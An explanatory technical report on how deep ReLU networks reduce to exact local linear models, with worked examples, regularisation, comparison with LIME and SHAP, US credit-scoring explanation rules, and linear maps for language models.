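# Interpretable deep ReLU networks: local linear models, the regularisation that keeps them readable, and the cost in accuracy

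## Fully connected networks and what it means for a model to explain itself

A deep ReLU network is a neural network whose inner units pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative values into zero. It has thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Such networks often predict well, but their users tend to call them black boxes because an analyst can print every number in one and still have no idea why it turned down a particular loan. Yet around almost every input, the network computes an ordinary linear formula, which a short calculation recovers exactly. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to use this fact to build models that a person can read, which is difficult because one network may contain a great many such formulas.

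### Linear and logistic regression

Linear regression is the usual yardstick for a readable model. It predicts a number from a list of inputs, or features, by a weighted sum:

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The w's are the coefficients and b is the intercept. If x₁ is the floor area of a flat in square metres and w₁ is 3,000, each extra square metre adds 3,000 to any flat's predicted price, provided the other inputs stay the same. The size of a coefficient depends on the unit of its input, so comparing coefficients makes sense only when the inputs are on a common scale. When two inputs rise and fall together, as floor area and number of rooms do, the fit can divide the effect between them almost arbitrarily and even give one coefficient the wrong sign. Both problems also affect the linear formulas inside a network.

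Logistic regression does the same job for a yes-or-no outcome. Here the weighted sum, η, is the logarithm of the odds, and the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^−η) turns it into a probability. Take an invented scorecard for loan default:

η = −3 + 0.7 × (missed payments) − 0.02 × (income in thousands)

An applicant with two missed payments and an income of 40,000 has η = −2.4, which gives a default probability of about 8%. A third missed payment raises η to −1.7 and the probability to about 15%. Each missed payment roughly doubles the odds of default (e^0.7 is about 2) for any applicant.

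### The fully connected network

A fully connected network stacks many such weighted sums. Each of its units, or neurons, takes a weighted sum of everything the previous layer puts out, adds a constant (its bias), and applies an activation function to the result. In a ReLU network, short for rectified linear unit, that function is max(0, z). With two hidden layers between input and output the whole computation is three lines long:

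z₁ = W₁x + b₁, h₁ = max(0, z₁)

z₂ = W₂h₁ + b₂, h₂ = max(0, z₂)

η = w₃h₂ + b₃

Here x is the list of inputs, and each row of the matrix W₁ holds the weights of one neuron in the first hidden layer. For a regression problem, η is the prediction itself; for a yes-or-no problem, the logistic function turns it into a probability, as before. The last layer of the network is therefore a linear or logistic regression, but it is hard to interpret because its inputs are the numbers in h₂, which don't correspond to quantities we have names for.

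Stacking layers is useful because the activation function between them lets the network represent nonlinear functions. Without it, W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ would multiply out to one matrix times x plus a constant, and even a fifty-layer network would reduce to a single linear regression.

The weights of a fully connected network can't be read like the coefficients of a linear model. Even a modest network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons each has 2,521 weights and biases. The weight connecting an input such as income to a neuron in the first layer may push the prediction up or down, depending on the weights in later layers, and it has no effect when the neuron's output is zero.

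Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the known answers. For numerical targets this is usually the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences. For yes-or-no targets it is usually the cross-entropy, which grows very large when the network gives a high probability to the wrong answer. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Software repeats this thousands of times, generally on small random batches of the data. The loss doesn't measure how readable the network is, and two networks with almost the same loss can differ a great deal in readability. An obvious remedy is to add a proxy for readability to the loss.

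### Penalties, and two measures of accuracy

The two classic penalties discourage large weights by adding a term to the loss. An L1 penalty adds λ Σ|w|, the sum of the weights' absolute values multiplied by a constant λ that the modeller chooses. An L2 penalty adds λ Σw², the sum of their squares multiplied by λ.

An L1 penalty can set weights to exactly zero, while an L2 penalty only shrinks them. Suppose the data alone would put one weight at 0.3 and another at 2, with losses of ½(w − 0.3)² and ½(w − 2)². An L2 penalty of λw² with λ = 0.5 halves both weights, to 0.15 and 1. An L1 penalty of λ|w| with the same λ subtracts up to 0.5 from each, which leaves them at 0 and 1.5. The L2 penalty pulls less strongly as a weight shrinks, but the L1 penalty pulls equally hard until the weight reaches zero. Just as a zero coefficient in a linear regression means that the model ignores an input, a zero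 weight in a network marks a connection that a reader can ignore.

Measuring whether a penalty has reduced accuracy requires test data, which are not used in training. For numerical predictions, the measure is again the mean squared error. For yes-or-no predictions, the usual measure is the AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Given 100 random pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, a model with an AUC of 0.80 will assign the defaulter the higher risk in about 80 of them. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so a model could overstate every borrower's risk by half and keep the same AUC. This matters to a lender who sets interest rates by the predicted probability.

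### Explanations from outside and from inside

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, which usually approximates the model without looking at its internals. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes random variations of one input, records the model's output on each, and fits a small linear model to the results. Its explanation therefore depends on the size of the neighbourhood around the input and on which variations are sampled. SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. Each feature's share is what it adds to the prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the features could enter. Common versions of SHAP fill in the features that have not yet entered with values from other records, which can produce combinations that no real person has.

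A dishonest modeller can exploit that reliance on artificial records. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, cite an attack that hides a model's bias from both methods. The attacker builds a model that applies a biased rule to realistic records and a harmless one to the artificial records that the explainer feeds it. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that even when the modeller is honest, nothing guarantees that the output of such a method describes what the network does. They point to earlier work in which two inputs that no person could tell apart received the same prediction but dramatically different explanations.

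A model is self-explanatory if its own parameters explain its predictions, without a second model fitted to imitate it. Logistic regression is the standard example. Its explanation consists of the same parameters it uses to make predictions, so its fidelity (how closely the explanation matches what the model computes) is perfect.

An explanation can match a network exactly and still be too large to understand. Chu and colleagues require an interpretation to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning that similar inputs receive similar explanations. They call a model interpretable if its decision features are given in closed form, as an explicit formula. A logistic regression on 5,000 inputs meets that standard, and so does a list of ten thousand short formulas, each valid for a handful of cases, though nobody could keep either in mind. Sudjianto and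 colleagues adopt a more demanding view from earlier work, that the interpretability of a complex model has to come from practical constraints. They list additivity, sparsity, monotonicity, near-orthogonality, linearity and smoothness. A ReLU network is already piecewise linear, but the modeller has to impose the other constraints.

### Why lenders want the reasons from the model itself

Much of this work comes from credit risk, where a bank has to explain its model to its regulators and to the applicants it turns down.

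For fifteen years, American supervisors' main guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Validation still includes a check of "conceptual soundness", which covers the model's design, its assumptions, the choice of data and the tests made during development. The agencies accept that for some models, examining the theory is less practical than using other evidence, such as interpretability measures and comparison with other models. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI, including a ReLU network that scores loan applications.

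The pressure is mild, though. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies wrote that the guidance sets no enforceable standards, that failure to follow it will not in itself bring supervisory criticism, and that it mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change also rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. In November 2026 the OCC issued a further framework for examiners on "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies now use for AI. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes it as aimed at generative and agentic systems, with conventional models left under the existing guidance. The framework does treat explainability as a factor in risk. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026)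 gives the test as whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties such as adverse action notices.

Those notices are the harder obligation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or explain how to obtain them. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretation published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually scored and to include every factor that was a principal reason. It adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

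The same commentary describes acceptable ways to choose the reasons, and they suit a linear model well. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. In the invented scorecard above, an applicant with four missed payments and an income of 30,000 gets 2.8 points of risk from missed payments and −0.6 from income. If the applicants who just pass average one missed payment and an income of 45,000, their figures are 0.7 and −0.9. The gaps are 2.1 and 0.3, so missed payments come first on the letter. The method needs a separate score for each factor. In a regression, that score is the coefficient times the input. A network treated as a black box has no such score, so a post-hoc method has to estimate one.

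In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that a model's opacity was no defence. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that the lender must be able to validate the approximation. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), an entry in the document library of the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy organisation, records that the circular was withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, without disputing the content of any of them, according to NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025).

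The duty to give reasons rests on the statute and the regulation, so it did not end with the circular. The Bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, but the core changes listed in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination by effect, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose lending programmes. They took effect on 21 July 2026 while a lawsuit against them was pending, according to the National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor*. States are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show rejected applicants all the data the AI used, and offer a way to correct errors, as Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

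None of these federal texts requires a lender to use a self-explanatory model. A bank may use a black-box model and explain its output with SHAP if the reasons are accurate. It must then show that they are accurate, a step that a self-explanatory model makes unnecessary.

### From OpenBox to a self-explanatory credit score

Specialists knew well before 2018 that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. That year, Chu and colleagues used this fact to explain networks' decisions. Their method, OpenBox, converts a trained network into an equivalent set of linear classifiers, each valid inside one flat-sided region of the input space, and explains a decision by the features that dominate the classifier for that region. It works for ReLU and other piecewise linear activation functions. The team also trained networks with sparse weights and with non-negative weights, and reported that these picked out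 more meaningful features.

Two years later Sudjianto and colleagues, from Wells Fargo, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Hong Kong, brought the idea to banking with a Python toolkit called Aletheia, which they applied to credit risk in home lending. In a step they call "unwrapping", the toolkit lists the linear formulas the network uses on the training data. It then plots their coefficients and checks how many cases each formula covers. Through this check they found what they call a critical issue in networks with more parameters than they need, which is that some formulas hold for only one training example or for examples of only one class. Aletheia merges the regions where these formulas hold into larger neighbouring regions after training.

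*Regularized ReLU Neural Network for Self-explanatory Credit Scoring Model*, a 2021 abstract, proposes an L1 penalty during training, which should leave the network with fewer linear formulas. With few enough formulas, the network can be considered "self-explainable" and provide its own reason codes for rejected applicants. The abstract notes that banks have long split applicants into segments and built a separate logistic scorecard for each. A ReLU network with a dozen linear pieces would be much the same, except that the segments would be learned during training. The abstract mentions an example on real credit applications but doesn't report the number of formulas or the accuracy, or specify how few formulas would be enough.

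Every ReLU network is made up of linear pieces that describe it exactly, but a modeller must add something to them before a person can use them.

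## Why a ReLU network is an exact linear model around each input

A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). This function is straight except for one bend at z = 0, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes each neuron as contributing a hinge. The points where z = 0 form a line when there are two inputs, and a flat surface called a hyperplane when there are more. On either side of this boundary, the neuron's output is a linear function of the inputs.

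For any given input, each ReLU in the network either outputs zero or passes its value through unchanged. Both operations are linear, so once we know which one each ReLU performs, the layers multiply out to a single linear formula, as they would in a network with no activation functions.

### Replacing the activation function with zeros and ones

The derivation uses slightly different notation from the three-line network above. A superscript in brackets marks the layer, and a subscript marks a single neuron or input. The weight matrices are numbered from zero, as in the derivation by Sudjianto and colleagues. W⁽⁰⁾ connects the inputs to the first hidden layer, W⁽¹⁾ connects the first hidden layer to the second, and W⁽ᴸ⁾ connects the last of the L hidden layers to the output η.

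Run an input x through the network and note, for every hidden neuron, whether it is on (z > 0) or off. This list is the activation pattern of x. Now write the states of the first layer down the diagonal of a square matrix D⁽¹⁾, with 1 for on, 0 for off, and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying z⁽¹⁾ by this matrix keeps the values of the neurons that are on and wipes out the rest, which is what the ReLU function does to them:

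max(0, z⁽¹⁾) = D⁽¹⁾z⁽¹⁾

The two sides are exactly equal, but D⁽¹⁾ depends on x, since another input may activate different neurons. Cheng, Na and Li (2026) point out that changes in these matrices are the network's only source of nonlinearity. Their method, *REALM*, builds a small set of linear models from a network's activation patterns.

With two hidden layers, the computation becomes:

h⁽¹⁾ = D⁽¹⁾(W⁽⁰⁾x + b⁽⁰⁾)

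h⁽²⁾ = D⁽²⁾(W⁽¹⁾h⁽¹⁾ + b⁽¹⁾)

η = W⁽²⁾h⁽²⁾ + b⁽²⁾

Put the first line into the second and the second into the third, then collect the terms:

η = W⁽²⁾D⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾D⁽¹⁾W⁽⁰⁾ x + W⁽²⁾D⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾D⁽¹⁾b⁽⁰⁾ + W⁽²⁾D⁽²⁾b⁽¹⁾ + b⁽²⁾

Everything in front of x is a product of known matrices and comes out as a row of plain numbers, one per input. The remaining terms add up to a constant. The same substitution works for any number of hidden layers and gives the coefficients w̃ and the intercept b̃ of the local linear model:

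w̃ = W⁽ᴸ⁾D⁽ᴸ⁾ … W⁽¹⁾D⁽¹⁾W⁽⁰⁾

b̃ = W⁽ᴸ⁾D⁽ᴸ⁾ … W⁽¹⁾D⁽¹⁾b⁽⁰⁾ + … + W⁽ᴸ⁾D⁽ᴸ⁾b⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᴸ⁾

Each bias passes through the later layers, and the D matrices along the way determine how much of it reaches the output. If every neuron in a layer is inactive, that layer's D is all zeros, so all the coefficients are zero and the network returns a constant. Sudjianto and colleagues call such an activation pattern trivial.

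Mathematicians would call η = w̃x + b̃ affine and reserve "linear" for formulas without an intercept. Most papers on interpretation use "linear" for both, as statisticians do in "linear regression".

The calculation takes only one ordinary run of the network to find the activation pattern, then a few matrix multiplications. Chu and colleagues show that, for a network of fixed size, the time to do this for a whole training set grows in proportion to the number of examples times the number of input features.

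They also tested the equivalence on two data sets of greyscale pictures, one of ankle boots and bags and the other of coats and pullovers. On 600 test images from each, they compared the network's predicted probabilities with those of its local linear models and those of LIME's fitted models. The local linear models matched the network on every image. LIME's models were slightly off on the boots and bags and far off on the coats and pullovers, and some of their predicted probabilities fell outside 0 to 1. The algebra guarantees the exact match, so the test mainly shows how far off an approximation can be on a network for which an exact answer is available.

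### A network worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output:

z₁ = x₁ − x₂, z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1

h₁ = max(0, z₁), h₂ = max(0, z₂)

u₁ = h₁ + h₂ − 1, u₂ = −h₁ + 2h₂

y = 2 max(0, u₁) + max(0, u₂) + 0.5

At the input (2, 1), z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 2, so both neurons in the first layer are on and pass their values along unchanged. Then u₁ = 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 and u₂ = −1 + 4 = 3, so both neurons in the second layer are also on, and y = 4 + 3 + 0.5 = 7.5.

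Since all four neurons are on, every "max" can go. That leaves u₁ = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 1 = 2x₁ − 2, and u₂ = −(x₁ − x₂) + 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2. The output is twice the first plus the second plus 0.5:

y = 5x₁ + 3x₂ − 5.5

At (2, 1) this gives 10 + 3 − 5.5 = 7.5, the same as before.

At (0, 3) the first neuron has z₁ = −3 and is off. The second has z₂ = 2. Then u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 4, so y = 2 + 4 + 0.5 = 6.5. With h₁ = 0, u₁ shrinks to x₁ + x₂ − 2 and u₂ to 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, and the formula becomes:

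y = 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.5

which gives 12 − 5.5 = 6.5 at (0, 3). The formula for (2, 1) would have given 3.5 there. A local linear model is exact where its pattern holds and can be badly wrong elsewhere.

The matrix formula gives the same coefficients. Multiplying the output weights (2, 1) by W⁽¹⁾, whose rows are (1, 1) and (−1, 2), gives (1, 4). These numbers measure how strongly each first-layer neuron affects the output when every second-layer neuron is on. Multiplying (1, 4) by W⁽⁰⁾, whose rows are (1, −1) and (1, 1), gives (5, 3). At (0, 3), the matrix D⁽¹⁾ has a zero for the first neuron, which changes (1, 4) to (0, 4) and the coefficients to (4, 4). The intercept is the same in both cases because the neuron that switched off has zero bias.

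A drawing of the network also shows where the coefficients come from. Each route from x₁ to the output contributes the product of its weights, and the coefficient of x₁ is the sum of these products. When every neuron is on, the four routes have products 2, −1, 2 and 2, which sum to 5. Switching off the first neuron closes the routes with products 2 and −1 and leaves a coefficient of 4. A coefficient can therefore be large because many modest products add up, or near zero because large products cancel.

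In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) compute the local coefficients this way, as products of the active weights along the network's paths. They want to find training labels that, if flipped, would change the prediction for one person. They write the local model without an intercept and call it an approximation. Omitting the intercept matters little for ranking training examples, but reproducing a prediction requires the biases. Without the intercept of −5.5, the prediction at (2, 1) would be 13 instead of 7.5.

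### Regions and their borders

The formula 5x₁ + 3x₂ − 5.5 holds for every input that switches all four neurons on. The first-layer neurons are both on when x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0. The simplified expressions for u₁ and u₂ then give the conditions for the second layer, 2x₁ − 2 > 0 and x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 > 0. All four conditions are linear inequalities in the original inputs, and x₁ + x₂ > 1 follows from the other three. The formula's region is therefore where x₁ > x₂, x₁ > 1 and x₁ + 3x₂ > 2.

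Chu and colleagues prove that this works in general. The weighted sums in the first hidden layer are always linear in x. Once a fixed activation pattern determines which first-layer neurons pass their values on, the sums in the second layer are also linear in x, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. In a ReLU network, each neuron's state therefore corresponds to one linear inequality, which restricts x to one side of a hyperplane. The region for that pattern is the overlap of these half-spaces.

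An overlap of half-spaces is a convex polytope, which has flat sides and contains the straight line between any two of its points. (Some regions, including the one above, stretch to infinity and are more strictly called polyhedra.) Convexity means that if two loan applicants fall in the same region, so does every possible applicant on the line between them, and the same formula scores them all.

The small network has nine regions in total. The table leaves out inequalities that follow from the others.

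| z₁, z₂ | u₁, u₂ | Inputs in the region | Local linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | on, on | x₁ > x₂, x₁ > 1, x₁ + 3x₂ > 2 | 5x₁ + 3x₂ − 5.5 |
| off, on | on, on | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 2 | 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.5 |
| off, on | off, on | x₁ ≤ x₂, 1 < x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5 |
| on, on | off, on | x₁ > x₂, x₁ ≤ 1, x₁ + 3x₂ > 2 | x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5 |
| on, on | on, off | x₁ > 1, x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 2 | 4x₁ − 3.5 |
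| on, off | on, off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ − x₂ > 1 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 1.5 |
| on, on | off, off | x₁ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 2 | 0.5 |
| on, off | off, off | x₁ > x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 | 0.5 |
| off, off | off, off | x₁ ≤ x₂, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0.5 |

Four neurons could form 16 patterns, but seven of these never occur. For instance, when z₁ is off and z₂ is on, u₂ equals 2h₂, which is positive, so u₂ can't be off. A later section covers how many regions larger networks have.

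The borders of the first layer are straight lines across the whole plane, but those of the second layer bend. The neuron u₁ switches at x₁ + x₂ = 2 where only z₂ is on, at x₁ = 1 where both first-layer neurons are on, and at x₁ − x₂ = 1 where only z₁ is on. These three pieces join at (1, 1) and (1, 0) to form one bent line. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) calls such a border a bent hyperplane. Each region still has straight sides, because the border bends only where it meets the border of an earlier neuron.

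The last three rows of the table have different activation patterns but the same formula. Many mathematicians define a "linear region" as the largest connected area with one formula, which would make these three regions one. The merged area isn't convex. It contains (0, 1) and (1, ⅓), where the network outputs 0.5, but not their midpoint. The formula would give 0.5 there too, while the network outputs about 0.83. The proof of convexity applies to regions defined by activation pattern, so this report counts each pattern's region separately, even when neighbouring regions share a formula.

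In the bottom row, u₂ is exactly zero over the whole region, because both of its inputs are zero and it has no bias. Sudjianto and colleagues count a neuron as on when z ≥ 0, and Cheng and colleagues only when z > 0, so they would assign these inputs different patterns. The prediction is 0.5 either way. Trained networks rarely have this ambiguity, since a bias of exactly zero is unlikely unless the modeller imposes it.

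### Why the pieces join and where the coefficients jump

A ReLU network's output does not jump when an input crosses from one region to another, because max(0, z) is continuous and so is any composition of continuous functions. In the worked network, the border between the regions of (2, 1) and (0, 3) is the line x₁ = x₂. At any point (t, t) on that line, both regions' formulas give 8t − 5.5.

*On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) shows more precisely that the formulas of two neighbouring regions differ by a constant multiple of the expression of the neuron that switches at their border. Subtracting 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.5 from 5x₁ + 3x₂ − 5.5 leaves x₁ − x₂, which is z₁. The multiple here is 1, which is how strongly the first neuron affects the output when the second layer is on. Since z₁ is zero on the border, the two formulas agree there, and their difference grows steadily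 with distance from the border.

The coefficients, however, jump from (5, 3) to (4, 4). Two nearly identical applicants on opposite sides of the border will receive almost the same prediction but different explanations, both correct. One aim of the penalties described later is to keep inputs away from such borders.

Inside a region, the coefficients equal the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs, because the gradient of a linear function is its list of coefficients. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 at (2, 1) raises y from 7.5 to 7.55, a slope of 5. Deep-learning software computes gradients automatically, so an analyst can get the coefficients without building the D matrices. The intercept is the output minus the sum of each coefficient times its input: 7.5 − (5 × 2 + 3 × 1) = −5.5. On a border the gradient doesn't exist, though software will still return a number, usually the slope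 from one of the two sides. The network is therefore linear around *almost* every input, since inputs on borders make up a vanishingly small part of the space.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the analyst should take the gradient of the score η rather than of the probability p. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the coefficients, so it varies between inputs even within a region and is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1.

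In a network without biases, the intercept is always zero, so the output is the gradient times the input. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019) used this to study networks that remove noise from photographs. For any pixel of the cleaned image, the local coefficients show which pixels of the noisy image the network averaged and with what weights. The networks without biases also worked well at noise levels outside their training range, where otherwise similar networks with biases did poorly. Removing the biases would be awkward in a credit model, because an applicant with zeros in every field would have to receive a score of exactly zero.

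### Which components keep the property

The derivation requires only that ReLU consists of straight pieces, so Chu and colleagues state it for any activation function of that kind. On each piece, the function is r × z + t for some slope r and constant t. The diagonal matrix then holds the slopes instead of zeros and ones, the constants become part of the biases, and the activation pattern records which piece each neuron is on. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative values by a small number such as 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so the diagonal entries are 1 or 0.01. Because no slope is zero, the coefficients are rarely zero, but the regions and the algebra stay the same.

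A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. For maxout units, the pattern records which sum is largest in each unit. That sum is larger than each of the others, and each of these comparisons is a linear inequality, so the regions are again convex polytopes.

Convolution, the standard operation in image networks, is a special case of a fully connected layer. It applies the same few weights at every position of the image, which is the same as multiplying by a large matrix with many zeros and repeated entries. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood and works like maxout.

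*Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhao, Singh and colleagues, 2021) combines max-pooling with a small ReLU network to classify Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. The model represents each word as a list of numbers and slides filters over groups of one, two or three words. Max-pooling keeps each filter's highest value for the review, and the ReLU network classifies the review from these values. Because max-pooling selects one group of words per filter, the team could trace every coefficient of the ReLU network back to a phrase in the text. However, they count regions only for the ReLU network. Two reviews in the same region share coefficients on the filter values, but the selected phrases usually sit in different places, so a formula in terms of the original text would differ between them.

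Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's values by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. During training it calculates both from the current batch of examples, so the output for one example depends on the others. At test time it uses stored averages, so it only multiplies by one constant and adds another, and an analyst can fold it into the neighbouring weights.

If a sigmoid (the logistic function) is applied only at the output, the score it takes as input is still exactly linear within each region, and a higher score always means a higher probability. The same holds for softmax, the version for several classes, which Chu and colleagues use in their networks. Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, instead clip the score to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping is piecewise linear, so the output of their networks is too,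 but each region needs two more inequalities. In their small example, the score with both hidden neurons on is 7x₁/3 − 2x₂ + 1. This exceeds 1 when x₂ is below 7x₁/6, so the region ends at the line x₂ = 7x₁/6, and beyond it the output stays at 1.

Using the same sigmoid inside the network means the network is no longer exactly linear around each input. The sigmoid's slope changes continuously, from 0.25 at z = 0 to about 0.20 at z = 1, so the network isn't linear in any region, however small. The hyperbolic tangent and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, have the same problem. Kim and colleagues suggest using a threshold to treat each sigmoid neuron as on or off. This produces an activation pattern, but the corresponding linear model is only an approximation.

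Unlike batch normalisation, layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation from the current example at test time as well as in training. It therefore divides one function of the input by another, and the result is curved. Softmax attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different words, is not locally linear either, for a similar reason. It takes a weighted average over the words of a text and computes the weights from the same words.

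### Linear maps for language models

Large language models are transformers, which contain most of the parts that break exact local linearity: softmax attention, normalisation by the input's own statistics, and smooth activation functions. Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025, also circulated as *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*) nevertheless reproduces their output with linear maps, to a relative error below 10⁻¹³. It demonstrates this on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

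The method relies on every operation in these models having the form A(x) · x, where A(x) is a multiplier that depends on the input x. GELU, for instance, is Φ(z) · z, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In attention, the multiplier is the set of weights. Golden runs the model on a text, records the value of every multiplier, and holds these values constant when computing the gradient. The result is the "detached Jacobian" (a Jacobian is the table of all the derivatives of a function with several outputs). It has one matrix for each token (a word or word fragment) of the text. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding up the products gives the vector from which the model predicts the next token.

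This closely resembles the derivation for ReLU networks, with frozen multipliers in place of the D matrices. A D matrix is constant throughout a region, so freezing it changes nothing there, whereas a GELU multiplier changes with z. At z = 1 the multiplier is about 0.84, so the frozen version, 0.84z, gives the correct output of 0.84. At z = 2 the frozen version gives 1.68, while GELU gives 1.95. The frozen slope is wrong even at z = 1, where the true slope is about 1.08. The frozen map therefore reproduces the output at one point but doesn't describe how the output responds to a change.

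It is easy to reproduce a function's output at one point. If a function returns 12 for the input 3, the line 4x does too, whatever the function does elsewhere. The tiny reconstruction error therefore confirms that Golden did the algebra correctly, but not that the matrices explain anything. Evidence for that has to come from what the matrices contain. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden breaks the matrices down into their strongest directions and translates these into words. The early layers give gibberish, but in later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit" appear before the model predicts "Golden". In a pilot test, a matrix taken from a phrase about the Golden Gate led the same family of models to mention the bridge in a sentence about a trip to Arizona. These results are suggestive, but a few examples don't establish how often the method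 works.

Golden acknowledges that the function isn't piecewise linear and that the detached Jacobian will be extremely different a short distance away from the chosen text. Golden argues that there is little need to know what happens between the vectors that stand for actual tokens, because a language model only receives those vectors. This is a fair reply to worries about tiny perturbations, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what would change if one word were different, because the matrices must be recomputed for the new text.

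*Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) freezes attention in the same way for another purpose, and compares this to freezing the statistics of batch normalisation. It calls the step an approximation that is exact only if the attention weights don't change with the input. The comparison fails on this condition because attention weights depend on the text by design, while batch normalisation uses the same statistics for every input at test time.

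In a ReLU network, the same linear formula holds throughout a region of inputs. In the worked network, with x₁ held at 2, the formula 5x₁ + 3x₂ − 5.5 is valid for every x₂ between 0 and 2, so a reader can calculate the effect of any change within that range without running the network again. All inputs in the region share the same coefficients, so a reviewer needs to examine them only once. When Chu and colleagues compared test images with their nearest neighbours, about half of the pairs had identical coefficients. Sharing saves less work when the regions are small. If a region contains only one applicant, its formula still covers small changes to that applicant's data, but the reviewer has to examine a new set of coefficients for the next applicant.

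## Reading a prediction from its local linear model

A program can do for a whole data set what the worked example did for two inputs. The unwrapping procedure of Sudjianto and colleagues takes four steps:

1. Run every example through the trained network and record its activation pattern as a string of ones and zeros.
2. Group the examples that share a string.
3. For each group, multiply out the weight matrices and that pattern's D matrices to get the coefficients and the intercept.
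4. Store these along with the number of examples in the group and their average outcome.

In the worked network, the inputs (2, 1) and (3, 1) have the string 1111 and share the formula 5x₁ + 3x₂ − 5.5. The inputs (0, 3) and (1, 4) have the string 0111 and share 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.5. The input (0.2, 0.3) has the string 0000 and gets the constant 0.5. Unwrapping the network on these five inputs therefore lists three local linear models, although the network has nine regions.

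The other six are missing because none of the five inputs falls in them. For a large network this is the only practical approach, since the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with its depth, its width and the number of inputs. The drawback is that a new applicant may have a pattern that no training example had, and so a formula that isn't on the list. The input (0.9, 0.6), with the string 1101, is an example. Chu and colleagues designed OpenBox to compute such a formula when it is first needed and add it to the list. The new formula is as exact as the others, but no reviewer has seen it before the lender uses it.

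### One applicant's score

Suppose that an invented credit network has this formula in one of its regions:

η = −3 + 0.6 × (missed payments) + 0.03 × (card balance as % of limit) − 0.02 × (income in thousands)

An applicant in the region has missed two payments, uses 90% of her card limit and earns 50,000. Her score is −0.1, which means a default probability of about 48%, and the lender turns her down. The table splits the score in two ways. The reference values are the averages for applicants in the same region who only just passed.

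| Feature | Her value | Coefficient × value | Reference value | Coefficient × (value − reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.08 |
| Card balance | 90 | 2.7 | 70 | 0.6 |
| Income | 50 | −1.0 | 55 | 0.1 |

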